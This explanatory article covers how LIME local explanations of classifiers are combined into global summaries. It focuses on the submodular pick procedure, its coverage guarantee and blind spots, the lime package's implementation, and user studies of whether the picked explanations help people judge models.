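# Combining Local Surrogate Explanations into a Global Summary of a Model

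## What is a local surrogate explanation, and why combine many of them?

A local surrogate explanation is a simple model that approximates a complex model near one input. The complex model might be a neural network or a forest of a thousand decision trees, too large for anyone to read. An analyst can still give it inputs and record its outputs, and a model studied only this way is called a black-box model. Near a single input, such as one film review, a short list of weighted words may reproduce those outputs quite well, so the list can serve as an explanation of that one prediction. But people who build, buy or audit a model usually want to understand all of it, and one way to do that is to explain many predictions and combine the results.

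LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is one of the most widely used methods for making local surrogates. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tried it on text and image classifiers. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) surveyed its many variants in *Which LIME should I trust?* and counted 21,343 papers citing the original as of January 2025.

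### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose a black-box model f takes a review and returns the probability that the review is positive. LIME describes the review x with a vector x′ of ones, one for each distinct word, however f represents the review internally. (For an image, the entries stand for patches of similar pixels.) LIME then follows five steps.

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes thousands of copies of the review and deletes words at random from each. In the default text version, which Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, analysed mathematically, LIME first draws how many distinct words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then draws the words. All occurrences of a word go together: if "good" appears ten times, a copy keeps all ten or loses all ten.
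2. Query the model. Each copy, 5,000 of them by default, goes through f, and LIME records the output.
3. Weight the samples by proximity. A copy z that has lost two words resembles the review more than one that has lost thirty, so it counts for more. Its weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance (cosine distance for text) and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
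4. Select K features. LIME runs a Lasso regression, which penalises the absolute size of the coefficients and so pushes most of them to exactly zero, and uses it to pick out K words.
5. Fit a linear model. A least-squares regression on those K words gives the final coefficients. The released code uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty on large coefficients, but Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words.

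In symbols, the explanation is the linear model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over all the perturbed copies, and z′ is the string of ones and zeros that shows which words a copy kept. Ω(g) is the complexity term, which is infinite if g has more than K non-zero weights and zero otherwise. The loss L measures how badly g matches f near x, so a lower loss means higher fidelity, the closeness of a surrogate's predictions to the black-box model's. Steps 4 and 5 approximate the best K words because finding them exactly is intractable.

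Suppose LIME explains a review by assigning coefficients of 0.60 to "superb", 0.30 to "plot" and 0.04 to "the", with an intercept of 0.05. Among texts much like this review, the presence of "superb" adds about 0.60 to the predicted probability of a positive review, "plot" adds about half as much, and "the" adds almost nothing. The surrogate gives 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.99 for the full review and 0.39 without "superb". Each coefficient is a local weight, and its sign gives the direction of the effect.

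Mardaoui and Garreau found that when the kernel is wide, the local weight of a word is roughly proportional to the black-box model's mean output over copies of the review that keep the word, minus its typical mean output over copies that keep some other word. These copies are all made by removing words from one review, so a word that the review lacks cannot receive a weight.

There is decent evidence that LIME can find the words a model relies on when there are only a few. Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to ten words per review so they knew which words affected each prediction. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of these words on average. The test did not cover the sign or size of the words' weights, and both kinds of model were simple enough to interpret without LIME.

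The sign of a weight is less reliable. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the local weight of the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, and the default is 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width. Repeated runs on the same input can also differ because the deletions are random, and Knab and colleagues list this instability among five recurring problems with the method. Combining hundreds of explanations may average out the random noise, but not necessarily the effect of a badly chosen kernel width.

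### Local importance and global importance

When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced their method, they warned that features important to the whole model may not be important near a particular input, and vice versa. A surrogate that is faithful near one input may therefore be unfaithful near another.

In a companion position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explained why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". Only the two words together produced the positive prediction, but a linear surrogate with one term per word can't represent a pair, so each word got a positive weight. That is a sensible explanation of this sentence, but a reader who applied it to the model in general would wrongly conclude that the model treats "bad" as praise. They also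 point out that a flexible model can use a feature in different ways depending on the other features, so local explanations may contradict one another without any of them being wrong.

A word's local weight can vary between documents even when the black-box model is linear and has a single fixed coefficient for each word. For such a model, Mardaoui and Garreau derived that LIME's weight is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its TF-IDF value in the document, which is high for words that are frequent in that document and rare elsewhere. They assumed a very wide kernel, but the formula also matched runs at the default width. The same word can therefore get a large weight in one review and a small one in the next. Its sign should stay the same, because TF-IDF is never negative. If a word's local weight clearly changes sign between reviews, and kernel width or sampling noise is not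 the cause, the black-box model may be doing something a linear model could not.

A theoretical result gives another reason not to rely on a single explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked how much an explanation tells someone who already knows the prediction. Many possible functions would give the same prediction as the black-box model on a given input, and only some of them would also receive the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this smaller set is less complex than the set that matches the prediction alone. Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which captures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They proved that the gradient at a point is not informative about differentiable functions in general. Intuitively, a function can have any slope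 at one point and still do nearly anything a short distance away.

They showed that explanations become informative if one can assume that the function is smooth or simple enough, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee that it holds throughout a neighbourhood. They treat LIME as an approximate gradient and did not prove a theorem about LIME itself. A collection of explanations at scattered inputs does not provide a neighbourhood guarantee. Their result weakens the case for relying on a single explanation, but it does not establish that five hundred would do better. That depends on how the black-box model behaves between the explained inputs.

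### The explanation matrix

The first step in combining explanations is to put them in a table with one row for each explained input, one column for each feature, and local weights as the entries. Ribeiro and colleagues call this table the explanation matrix, W, and use the absolute values of the weights, which drops the direction of each effect. The invented example below covers five film reviews and four words. It keeps the signs, and positive weights favour the class "positive review".

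| | the | superb | plot | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Review 3 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Review 4 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Review 5 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for Review 1 is the explanation given above, without its intercept. Comparing the rows shows patterns that no single row does. The word "the" appears in every explanation and always has a small weight. "Superb" and "dull" have the largest weights in the table, but each occurs in only one explanation. "Plot" raises the prediction for two reviews and lowers it for two others by the same amount. This could happen if the black-box model responds to the words around "plot", as in "a clever plot" and "what plot there is".

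The zeros in W are ambiguous. A zero under "plot" for Review 5 may mean that the review does not contain the word, or that it does but LIME left it out of the K words it selected. The difference matters for most purposes.

Practitioners often build such tables from SHAP values instead of LIME. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features of one input as players in a cooperative game. Each feature receives a share of the gap between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction, and the shares add up exactly to this gap. A feature's share, its Shapley value, is the change in the expected prediction when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

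LIME weights and SHAP values should not go in the same table. Lundberg and Lee showed that a weighted linear regression much like LIME's can compute Shapley values, but only with a particular kernel, which is not the one LIME usually uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also trace the two methods to different conventions. SHAP values depend on a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, and LIME weights depend on a choice about which perturbed inputs count as nearby. They argue that when two such methods explain a prediction differently, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct before choosing the assumptions. Such differences are common. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

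That disagreement has prompted another kind of combining, which uses similar terms for a different purpose. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) explain a single input with LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that finds rules under which the prediction stays the same. They score each explanation for complexity, faithfulness and stability, turn the scores into weights, and merge the three feature rankings into one. The result still explains only one prediction. Repeating this for every input would change the contents of each row of the table, but it would leave open how to combine the rows into a summary of the model.

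### From the table to the model

One of the three main ways to summarise an explanation matrix is to pick rows. Nobody will read ten thousand explanations, so an algorithm chooses a handful for a person to read. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed the best-known procedure, submodular pick, in the same paper as LIME. The person sees each chosen explanation intact, with its text and signs, but what they learn about the other inputs depends entirely on which rows the algorithm chose.

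Pooling instead reduces each feature's column to one global importance score, for instance by averaging. The score includes every explained input but doesn't show any of them individually. Pooling has become routine with SHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees: From Local Explanations to Global Understanding* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to tree-based models, and *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) counts five methods in that work for combining many local explanations. A single score per word is a problem for a word like "plot", whose effect can differ from one input to another.

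The remaining option is to keep a few of the local surrogates as a proxy set that stands in for the rest. Reviews 2 and 4 have identical weights in the table, so if their intercepts are also close, one surrogate can probably serve for both. The summary is then a small collection of linear models, each good for some of the inputs. Because these models make predictions, an analyst can measure the summary's fidelity directly. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* takes a related approach, fusing local explanations step by step up a tree, from single inputs towards the whole dataset.

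An analyst can also skip local explanations and fit one simple model, such as a decision tree or a set of rules, directly to the black-box model's outputs over the whole data distribution. This model is called a global surrogate. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) distinguishes global explanations from local ones on this basis, and notes that local methods can run on models too complex for any simple global surrogate to represent faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in their position paper that global explanations are often either not interpretable or too simplistic to represent the original model. The same criticism applies to a short summary of many local explanations, which also has to describe a complex model in a form a person can read.

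## How does submodular pick choose which explanations to show?

Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick for someone who must decide whether to trust a model but has time to read perhaps ten explanations out of thousands. They call that limit the budget, B, and they call the procedure SP-LIME when it is combined with LIME. Tools for choosing raw examples to inspect already existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues argued that raw examples reveal too little about a model and that the choice should take the explanations into account.

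Submodular pick is meant to choose explanations that show the features that matter most to the model, without repetition. A classifier in the paper that introduced the method shows why this could be useful. It distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, partly by using header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training posts, so it would probably appear in many explanations. A procedure that favours widely used features should bring it to a reader's attention quickly.

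### The importance score, the coverage function and the greedy loop

From the absolute weights in W, the procedure gives each feature j a global importance score:

I_j = √( Σ_i |W_ij| )

The sum runs over all the explained inputs, so a feature scores highly if it has large weights, appears in many explanations, or both. The square root keeps the features in the same order but changes how their scores add up. A feature with a summed weight of 1.0 scores 1.0, while two features with summed weights of 0.3 score 0.55 each, or 1.10 together. An explanation that shows the two weaker features therefore scores higher than one that shows only the stronger feature. Ribeiro and colleagues used this formula for text and left the equivalent for images to future work. Other formulas can rank the same features differently.

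The score of a set V of explanations is its feature coverage:

c(V, W, I) = Σ_j I_j · 1[ some i in V has |W_ij| > 0 ]

The bracketed term is 1 if at least one explanation in V gives feature j a non-zero weight, and 0 otherwise. Feature coverage is thus the total importance of the features that a reader of V would see at least once. Showing a feature five times earns no more than showing it once. The pick problem is to find the set of at most B explanations with the highest feature coverage, and submodular pick solves it approximately:

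1. Explain every candidate input and build W.
2. Compute I_j for every feature.
3. Start with an empty set V.
4. For each explanation outside V, compute its gain, which is the total importance of the features it would show for the first time.
5. Add the explanation with the largest gain to V, and return to step 4 until V contains B explanations.

Step 1 takes nearly all the time. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls the need to run LIME on every input a major challenge. When Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to compare two classifiers, they changed step 5 so that the picks alternated between the two classifiers' explanations.

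### A worked example with five reviews

The film reviews from the previous section give these importance scores:

- "the": √0.20 = 0.447
- "superb": √0.60 = 0.775
- "plot": √1.20 = 1.095
- "dull": √0.50 = 0.707

"Plot" ranks above "superb" and "dull", even though they have larger weights, because four explanations use it. With a budget of two, the greedy loop makes the following comparisons.

| | Words in the explanation | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 |
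|---|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | the, superb, plot | 2.317 | already picked |
| Review 2 | the, plot | 1.543 | 0 |
| Review 3 | the, plot, dull | 2.250 | 0.707 |
| Review 4 | the, plot | 1.543 | 0 |
| Review 5 | the | 0.447 | 0 |

Submodular pick chooses Review 1 in the first round. In the second round, "the" and "plot" add no more coverage, and it chooses Review 3 because that is the only review that shows "dull". Together the two reviews show all four words, so their feature coverage is 3.024, the maximum.

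Both chosen explanations give "plot" a weight of +0.30, so a reader who sees only these two would reasonably conclude that the model treats "plot" as a sign of a positive review. The word has a weight of −0.30 in Reviews 2 and 4, but showing either would add a gain of zero because every word in their explanations has already appeared. A larger budget does not reliably help. After Reviews 1 and 3, every remaining explanation has a gain of zero, so a third pick is arbitrary and could be Review 5, whose explanation contains only "the".

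### What submodularity guarantees

The procedure takes its name from a property of the coverage function. A function of sets is submodular if an item never adds more to a large set than it would add to a smaller set inside it. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2023), which uses the property to choose examples for a language model's prompt, gives the formal condition. For all sets X ⊆ Y and any item x outside Y,

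f(X ∪ {x}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {x}) − f(Y).

Feature coverage satisfies this condition because adding an explanation increases coverage only through features that V does not already show. A larger V shows at least the same features, so the gain cannot grow as V grows. For example, Review 3 would add 2.250 to an empty set but only 0.707 after Review 1 has been added.

Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of explanations grows. Trying every set is impractical even at modest sizes, since there are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five explanations from a thousand. The greedy loop chooses five from a thousand with 4,990 gain calculations.

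The greedy loop can miss the best set of explanations. Suppose it must pick two of three explanations, which contain the words "acting" and "pace", "pace" and "script", and "script" and "music", and every weight is 0.25. "Pace" and "script" each occur twice and score 0.707, while "acting" and "music" each score 0.5. The loop first takes the explanation with "pace" and "script", which scores 1.414, and either remaining explanation adds only 0.5, for a total of 1.914. The first and last explanations together would have scored 2.414 and shown all four words.

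Submodularity limits how far greedy selection can fall short of the best coverage. Let OPT be the best coverage that B explanations can reach, and let V be the set chosen so far, with coverage c(V). Adding the whole best set to V would bring the coverage to at least OPT. Because gains diminish, the separate gains of those B explanations add up to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them would close at least 1/B of the gap between c(V) and OPT. The greedy choice closes at least as much. Each round therefore leaves at most a fraction (1 − 1/B) of the gap, and B rounds leave at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the original gap, a fraction that is always below 1/e, or about 0.37.

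The greedy loop therefore always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which uses the same algorithm to choose local models, gives a tighter bound for k picks, 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k, and credits it to Nemhauser and colleagues. This guarantees 75 per cent for two picks and about 67 per cent for five. In the example with "acting" and "pace", the loop reached 79 per cent.

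The 63 per cent guarantee is relative only to the best set of the same size from the same candidates. If the model uses thousands of words and each explanation shows ten, even the best five explanations show at most fifty words, and the picked set is guaranteed to cover at least 63 per cent of their total importance. The proof also takes the local weights in W as given, so it would hold even if the kernel width were badly chosen and half the weights had the wrong sign.

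Most importantly, the guarantee does not ensure that the picked explanations represent the model. In the film example, the greedy loop reached the maximum possible coverage, which is more than the guarantee requires, and the reader still came away with the wrong idea about "plot". A better search would not have helped, because the problem was the quantity that the loop maximises.

### What feature coverage leaves out

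Feature coverage does not depend on the sign of a weight, because the importance score uses absolute values and the coverage function only checks whether a weight is non-zero. Ignoring the sign is defensible if the reader mainly wants to know which features the model uses. For example, someone who finds "Posting" in an explanation of a religion classifier has learned that something is wrong, whichever class the word favours. Ignoring the sign is much less defensible if the reader also wants to know how those features affect the model's predictions.

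An analyst could fix this by splitting each column in two, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. In the film example, "plot" would become two features, each with a score of 0.775. Review 1 would still be picked first, but the second pick would be Review 2 or Review 4, because each would gain 0.775 from the negative "plot", compared with 0.707 for Review 3 from "dull". The reader would see "plot" with both positive and negative weights, but would need a third explanation to see "dull".

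The size of a weight in the chosen explanation does not affect coverage either. Suppose that Review 1 also contained "dull", in the phrase "never dull", and that LIME gave it a weight of −0.01. Review 1 would then show all four words and reach the maximum coverage by itself. Review 3, where "dull" has a weight of −0.50, would have a gain of zero. The reader might see "dull" only once, with a weight so small that it looks irrelevant.

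Submodular pick could take the size of weights into account and keep its 63 per cent guarantee. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* proves that a function that returns the largest weight in a set is submodular, whatever the weights are, and that sums of such functions are submodular too. One could therefore replace the yes-or-no term for each feature with the largest absolute weight the feature has in any chosen explanation. Review 3 would then still have a substantial gain after Review 1, because its weight for "dull" is fifty times as large.

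Submodular pick also needs sparse explanations. If every explanation gives every feature a non-zero weight, each row of W covers the same features, all the gains after the first pick are zero, and the selection is arbitrary. A table of SHAP values is often close to this, since few of them are exactly zero. Submodular pick works on LIME explanations because LIME sets most weights to zero, so the picks depend heavily on K, the number of features each explanation may use, and on the rule that selects those features.

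Longer explanations have an advantage, because adding a feature never lowers the coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues limited this effect by using the same explanation length K for every input. But if K is ten, a review with only six distinct words can have at most six features in its explanation, and will tend to be passed over for a longer review. If K varied with the input, an option they mentioned and left to future work, the procedure would favour the inputs with the most complicated explanations, which may be the least typical inputs.

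Feature coverage also treats every column as separate. A reader who has seen "film" in one explanation learns little from seeing "movie" in another, but the procedure counts "movie" as new. If the vocabulary has many near-synonyms, some of the explanations the procedure picks may repeat behaviour that others already show.

This doesn't mean that the picks are worse than random ones, and there is some evidence on how varied they are. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) compared submodular pick with random selection and with its own method, which divides the data into groups and fits a linear model to each. It measured the average distance from each chosen point to its nearest chosen neighbour, so a higher value means a more spread-out selection.

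| | Spread of feature importances | Spread of predictions | Spread of feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* | 0.68 | 8.69 | 3.80 |
| Submodular pick | 0.63 | 4.38 | 3.20 |
| Random selection (mean of 10 runs) | 0.60 | 3.87 | 3.75 |

In one small comparison, the examples chosen by submodular pick were only slightly more varied than a random selection in their explanations and predictions, and less varied in their inputs. The comparison was published to promote a rival method, and variety is a debatable goal because a set of outliers would score very well on it. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that covering the important features automatically produces a diverse sample of the model's behaviour.

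Descriptions of submodular pick sometimes overstate what its objective does. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) says the method chooses the instances that best explain the model's global decision boundaries, but the coverage function has no term for decision boundaries. The survey is more cautious about its own example, in which submodular pick chose six explanations of a classifier for three species of iris. It calls the result only "kind of global" because the reader sees a small sample of the model's behaviour, and adds that showing more explanations can make the model harder to understand.

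### The version in the lime package

LIME's creators released a Python package whose reference manual, *lime package*, documents a class named SubmodularPick. By default, the class draws a random sample of 1,000 inputs, explains each with up to ten features, and returns five explanations. It can also explain the whole dataset instead of a sample.

By default, the package uses forward selection for up to six features, adding one at a time. For more than six, it fits a model with all the features and keeps those with the largest product of absolute weight and feature value. It uses the original paper's Lasso selection only if the analyst asks for it. Feature coverage depends only on which features are selected, so changing the selection rule can change which explanations submodular pick chooses, even when the black-box model and the data stay the same.

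For tabular data, the package by default splits each numerical feature into quartiles and treats each range as a separate feature. "Petal width up to 0.3 cm" and "petal width above 1.8 cm" then have separate columns in W. This partly makes up for the missing signs, because a measurement that counts toward a prediction when it is low and against it when it is high will occupy at least two columns, and showing both increases the coverage that submodular pick maximizes.

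If an analyst turns this binning off and lets each explanation use all the features, the tie described above occurs in practice. With a model that classifies irises from four measurements, every row has the same four features, so no row is a better pick than any other. With a house-price model that has eleven numerical features and two categorical ones, the numerical features appear in every row, so the picks depend entirely on the categorical features, and a row can stand out only if its house has an unusual category.

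The code breaks ties by keeping the last candidate it examined. For a random sample, the choice is effectively random because the code shuffles the rows first. With the five film reviews in table order and a budget of three, the third pick would be Review 5. The loop always returns the number of explanations the user requested, without warning when the later ones add nothing.

The code stores signed weights in W but takes their absolute values before computing importance and coverage, as in the paper. The explanations it returns keep their signs. By default, the package explains only the class with the highest predicted probability for each input. Suppose "superb" pushes two reviews towards "positive", but the model predicts "negative" for one of them. The word will have a positive weight in one explanation and a negative weight in the other, although its effect on the model is the same.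 Anyone comparing the picked explanations has to check which class each one refers to.

A more serious problem arises when the analyst requests several classes. The code then adds up a feature's signed weights across those classes for each input and stores the total in a single cell of W. If an iris's petal length has weights of −0.08 for the species setosa, −0.18 for versicolor and +0.26 for virginica, the total is zero. The weights cancel because the three class probabilities always add up to one, so whatever a feature adds to one class it must take from the others. If the analyst requests all the classes and each explanation uses the same features, every cell of W is zero apart from rounding error, which makes the importance scores and the picks meaningless. The same happens with a two-class model when the analyst requests both classes, since each weight for one class is the negative of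 the weight for the other.

An analyst can avoid this by running the procedure separately for each class or by taking absolute values before adding. Running it by class also gives a clearer answer, because "which features matter for virginica" is a more definite question than "which features matter". Either way, the method needs a model that outputs classes or a single number. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that LIME can explain each word that a text-generating model produces, whereas SP-LIME assumes a model that assigns a class to a whole text.

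### Reuse with other explanations

The greedy loop needs only a matrix of non-negative numbers, so others have applied it to explanations from different methods. Huang, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *GraphLIME*, adapted LIME to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network from each node's features and those of its neighbours. To explain one node, their method collects all the nodes within a few links of it and the model's predictions for them, instead of perturbing the input. It then uses a nonlinear variant of the Lasso to find the features those predictions depend on most. They reuse submodular pick to choose which nodes to show.

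The coefficients in GraphLIME-style explanations measure the strength of a dependence and cannot be negative. Submodular pick therefore discards no signs, but the chosen explanations don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. A reader who saw LIME's explanation of Review 2 would notice that "plot" had a negative coefficient. A GraphLIME-style explanation would list "plot" as important for both Reviews 1 and 2.

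*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper by LIME's creators on the rules that the Anchor method produces, also uses the greedy search. There, the search aims to cover the inputs to which the rules apply instead of the features they mention. In simulations on two tabular datasets, one on hospital readmissions and the other the standard benchmark *adult*, submodular pick covered far more inputs than random selection at the same precision.

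*ExplainReduce* applies the same greedy method to local surrogates. At each step it picks the surrogate that adds most to input coverage, the share of inputs for which at least one chosen surrogate predicts the black-box output within a set error. The 63 per cent guarantee still holds, because input coverage is submodular for the same reason as feature coverage. In the film example, Reviews 2 and 4 would count as covered only if the surrogate from Review 1 or Review 3 predicted their outputs closely enough. Sharing the word "plot" would not be sufficient.

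## Do explanations chosen by submodular pick help people judge a model?

The best evidence that explanations chosen by submodular pick help comes from three experiments that Ribeiro and colleagues published with the method. In all three, these explanations worked better than explanations of randomly chosen inputs. But each experiment measured only how well someone could spot features that a model should not be using, which is just part of judging a model. Few researchers seem to have tested the method on people since then, and the most direct later test, on a different kind of task, found no advantage over random examples.

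### A simulated choice between two models

Ribeiro and colleagues began with a program that follows fixed rules to simulate a user, because they could repeat its choices hundreds of times. They added ten artificial features to datasets of book and DVD reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 per cent of the reviews in one class and 20 per cent in the other, so a model could raise its accuracy by using it. In the test data, each feature appeared in 10 per cent of the reviews in both classes, so it did not help prediction.

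They then trained pairs of random forests, with 30 trees each, until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points. Validation accuracy could not reveal which forest was better. The simulated user chose between them as follows:

1. It looked at B explanations of validation reviews and marked every artificial feature in them as untrustworthy.
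2. It went through the whole validation set and discounted the marked features in each explanation. If the local surrogate's prediction changed, it counted that prediction as untrustworthy.
3. It chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions.

The choice was correct if the chosen forest had the higher test accuracy. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick led to the correct choice more often than any other combination, and its advantage over LIME with random picks was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

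A small budget favours submodular pick because a small random sample often misses an artificial feature. A given artificial feature appears in about 15 per cent of the validation reviews, so five randomly chosen reviews will all lack it about 44 per cent of the time (0.85⁵), and ten will all lack it about 20 per cent of the time. Explanations of those reviews cannot show the feature. Submodular pick chooses from the explanations of every validation review, so it can find one that shows the feature.

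However, the simulated user suited the method almost perfectly. It recognised every artificial feature without error and needed to see each one only once, and feature coverage rewards showing each feature once. Step 2 also used the explanations of every validation review, which a person with time for only ten explanations would not read. The experiment is a useful check that the procedure works as its designers intended, but it provides little evidence of what a person would learn from the picks.

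### Crowd workers and the newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues then gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a similar choice between two classifiers that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One was the classifier described earlier, which used words such as "Posting" and "Host". The other was trained on a cleaned version of the same posts, with many of the features that would not generalise removed. To estimate how the classifiers would perform in practice, the researchers collected 819 web pages on each subject.

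| | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on held-out accuracy would have chosen the wrong classifier. The workers knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side with the documents. Each worker inspected six documents, with six words per explanation, and then said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The experiment used 100 workers for each combination of explanation method and selection method.

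Workers in every group were good at choosing the better classifier. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 89 per cent of those shown LIME explanations chose it when submodular pick selected the documents, compared with 75 per cent when the documents were selected at random. Submodular pick also helped when the explanations came from a simpler method that removes words one at a time until the prediction changes.

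With 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 14-point gap runs from roughly 4 to 24 points. Submodular pick probably helped these workers, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment had no group that saw the documents without explanations, so we can't tell from it how much the explanations contributed. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study, though, in which people failed to notice the serious problems in the newsgroup data even after examining many of a classifier's mistakes.

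### Removing words to improve a classifier

In the last of the three experiments, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Every worker saw ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. The first round had ten workers and produced ten classifiers. Five new workers examined each of these, producing 50 classifiers, and a third round produced 250. The workers never saw the web pages that the researchers used to measure accuracy.

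The original classifier was barely better than guessing on the new web pages. Accuracy on these pages rose over the three rounds, and rose more with submodular pick than with random selection. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier needed just under 11 minutes of human work, which is little for the improvement.

The number of deleted words helps explain the difference. Over three rounds, workers deleted an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random selection. Three rounds can show at most 300 different words, so workers with submodular pick deleted at least two thirds of the different words they saw. Random selection tends to repeat common words, so workers have fewer different words to delete. That alone could account for the 43 extra deletions with submodular pick. Seeing more different words helps someone who wants to clean a dataset,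 but a worker can delete "Posting" without understanding how the classifier uses it.

The 250 final classifiers are also weaker evidence than 250 independent ones would be, because they all descend from the choices of the same ten workers. Still, the workers mostly agreed. Of the 200 words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them.

### What the 2016 comparisons leave open

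Random selection is a weak baseline because, unlike submodular pick, it doesn't use the explanations of all the candidate inputs. A fairer baseline would also use them, for example by giving workers a list of the words with the highest global importance scores. If the aim is to find words like "Posting", such a list might work just as well and would take less time to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test this, so their results don't show that people benefit from seeing whole explanations instead of a ranked list of words.

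They also did not test the importance formula separately from the rest of the procedure. Several other scores might have given similar results with the same greedy loop. Later tests that remove features examine the formula more directly, but without human readers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* argues more broadly that evidence for a local explanation method does not carry over to a set of its explanations, because the selection algorithm needs its own validation.

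The spurious features were also easy to recognise. The simulated user knew which features were artificial, and most people can see that "Host" has nothing to do with whether a post is about atheism. A lender inspecting a credit model may not be able to tell from an explanation whether a feature like the age of an applicant's oldest account is a legitimate predictor or an accident of the data.

Another experiment in the same paper did not use submodular pick, though it is sometimes taken as support for the whole approach. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as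 a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The researchers chose those ten photographs themselves, and the two mistakes were probably very informative. Feature coverage gives no preference to mistakes, though there is some evidence that it should. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, found that people became significantly better at predicting a model's behaviour when they saw explanations of misclassified inputs and of counterfactuals, which are similar inputs that receive a different prediction. The improvement was clearest with LIME. Explained mistakes would therefore be a tougher comparison for submodular pick than a random sample.

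### Later user studies

*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) is the closest thing to an independent replication. The study tested whether examples with explanations could teach people to recognise fake hotel reviews, using 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 invented by crowd workers. A linear classifier could tell them apart with 86.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, including that people would learn more from selected examples than from random ones.

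They randomly assigned 480 crowd workers to six groups of 80. One group had no training. The others learned from ten random examples, ten examples chosen by submodular pick, ten chosen by a new method called spaced repetition, a list of written guidelines, or the guidelines combined with spaced repetition. For each example, the worker first guessed whether the review was genuine and then saw the answer, the classifier's prediction and its ten most important words. Afterwards, each worker judged 20 new reviews without help.

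Every trained group scored about 60 per cent, with no significant differences between them. The random examples (p = 0.007) and the guidelines (p = 0.018) led to statistically significant improvements over no training, but submodular pick and spaced repetition did not. Spaced repetition counts a feature only if it appears in two examples at least three places apart.

A small advantage for submodular pick could have gone undetected with 80 people per group. The study also differed from the 2016 experiments. Its explanations were the coefficients of the linear classifier itself, not LIME weights, and its workers were trying to learn a task from a model instead of deciding whether to trust it. Still, the result suggests that the 2016 advantage depended on the task. Interviews that Lai and colleagues held with 16 students beforehand suggest a reason. All twelve students who had seen selected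 examples were confused about why the highlighted words indicated a genuine or deceptive review. Seven fell back on memorising words such as "Chicago" or matching patterns. With the newsgroup classifiers, workers only had to notice that a word was irrelevant.

People's own ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. In the same experiment, 73.8 per cent of the trained workers said the training was useful. They rated the guidelines significantly more useful than the random examples, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Knab and colleagues note that many papers on LIME and its variants ask participants to rate explanations, and urge researchers to run user studies more consistently and scientifically.

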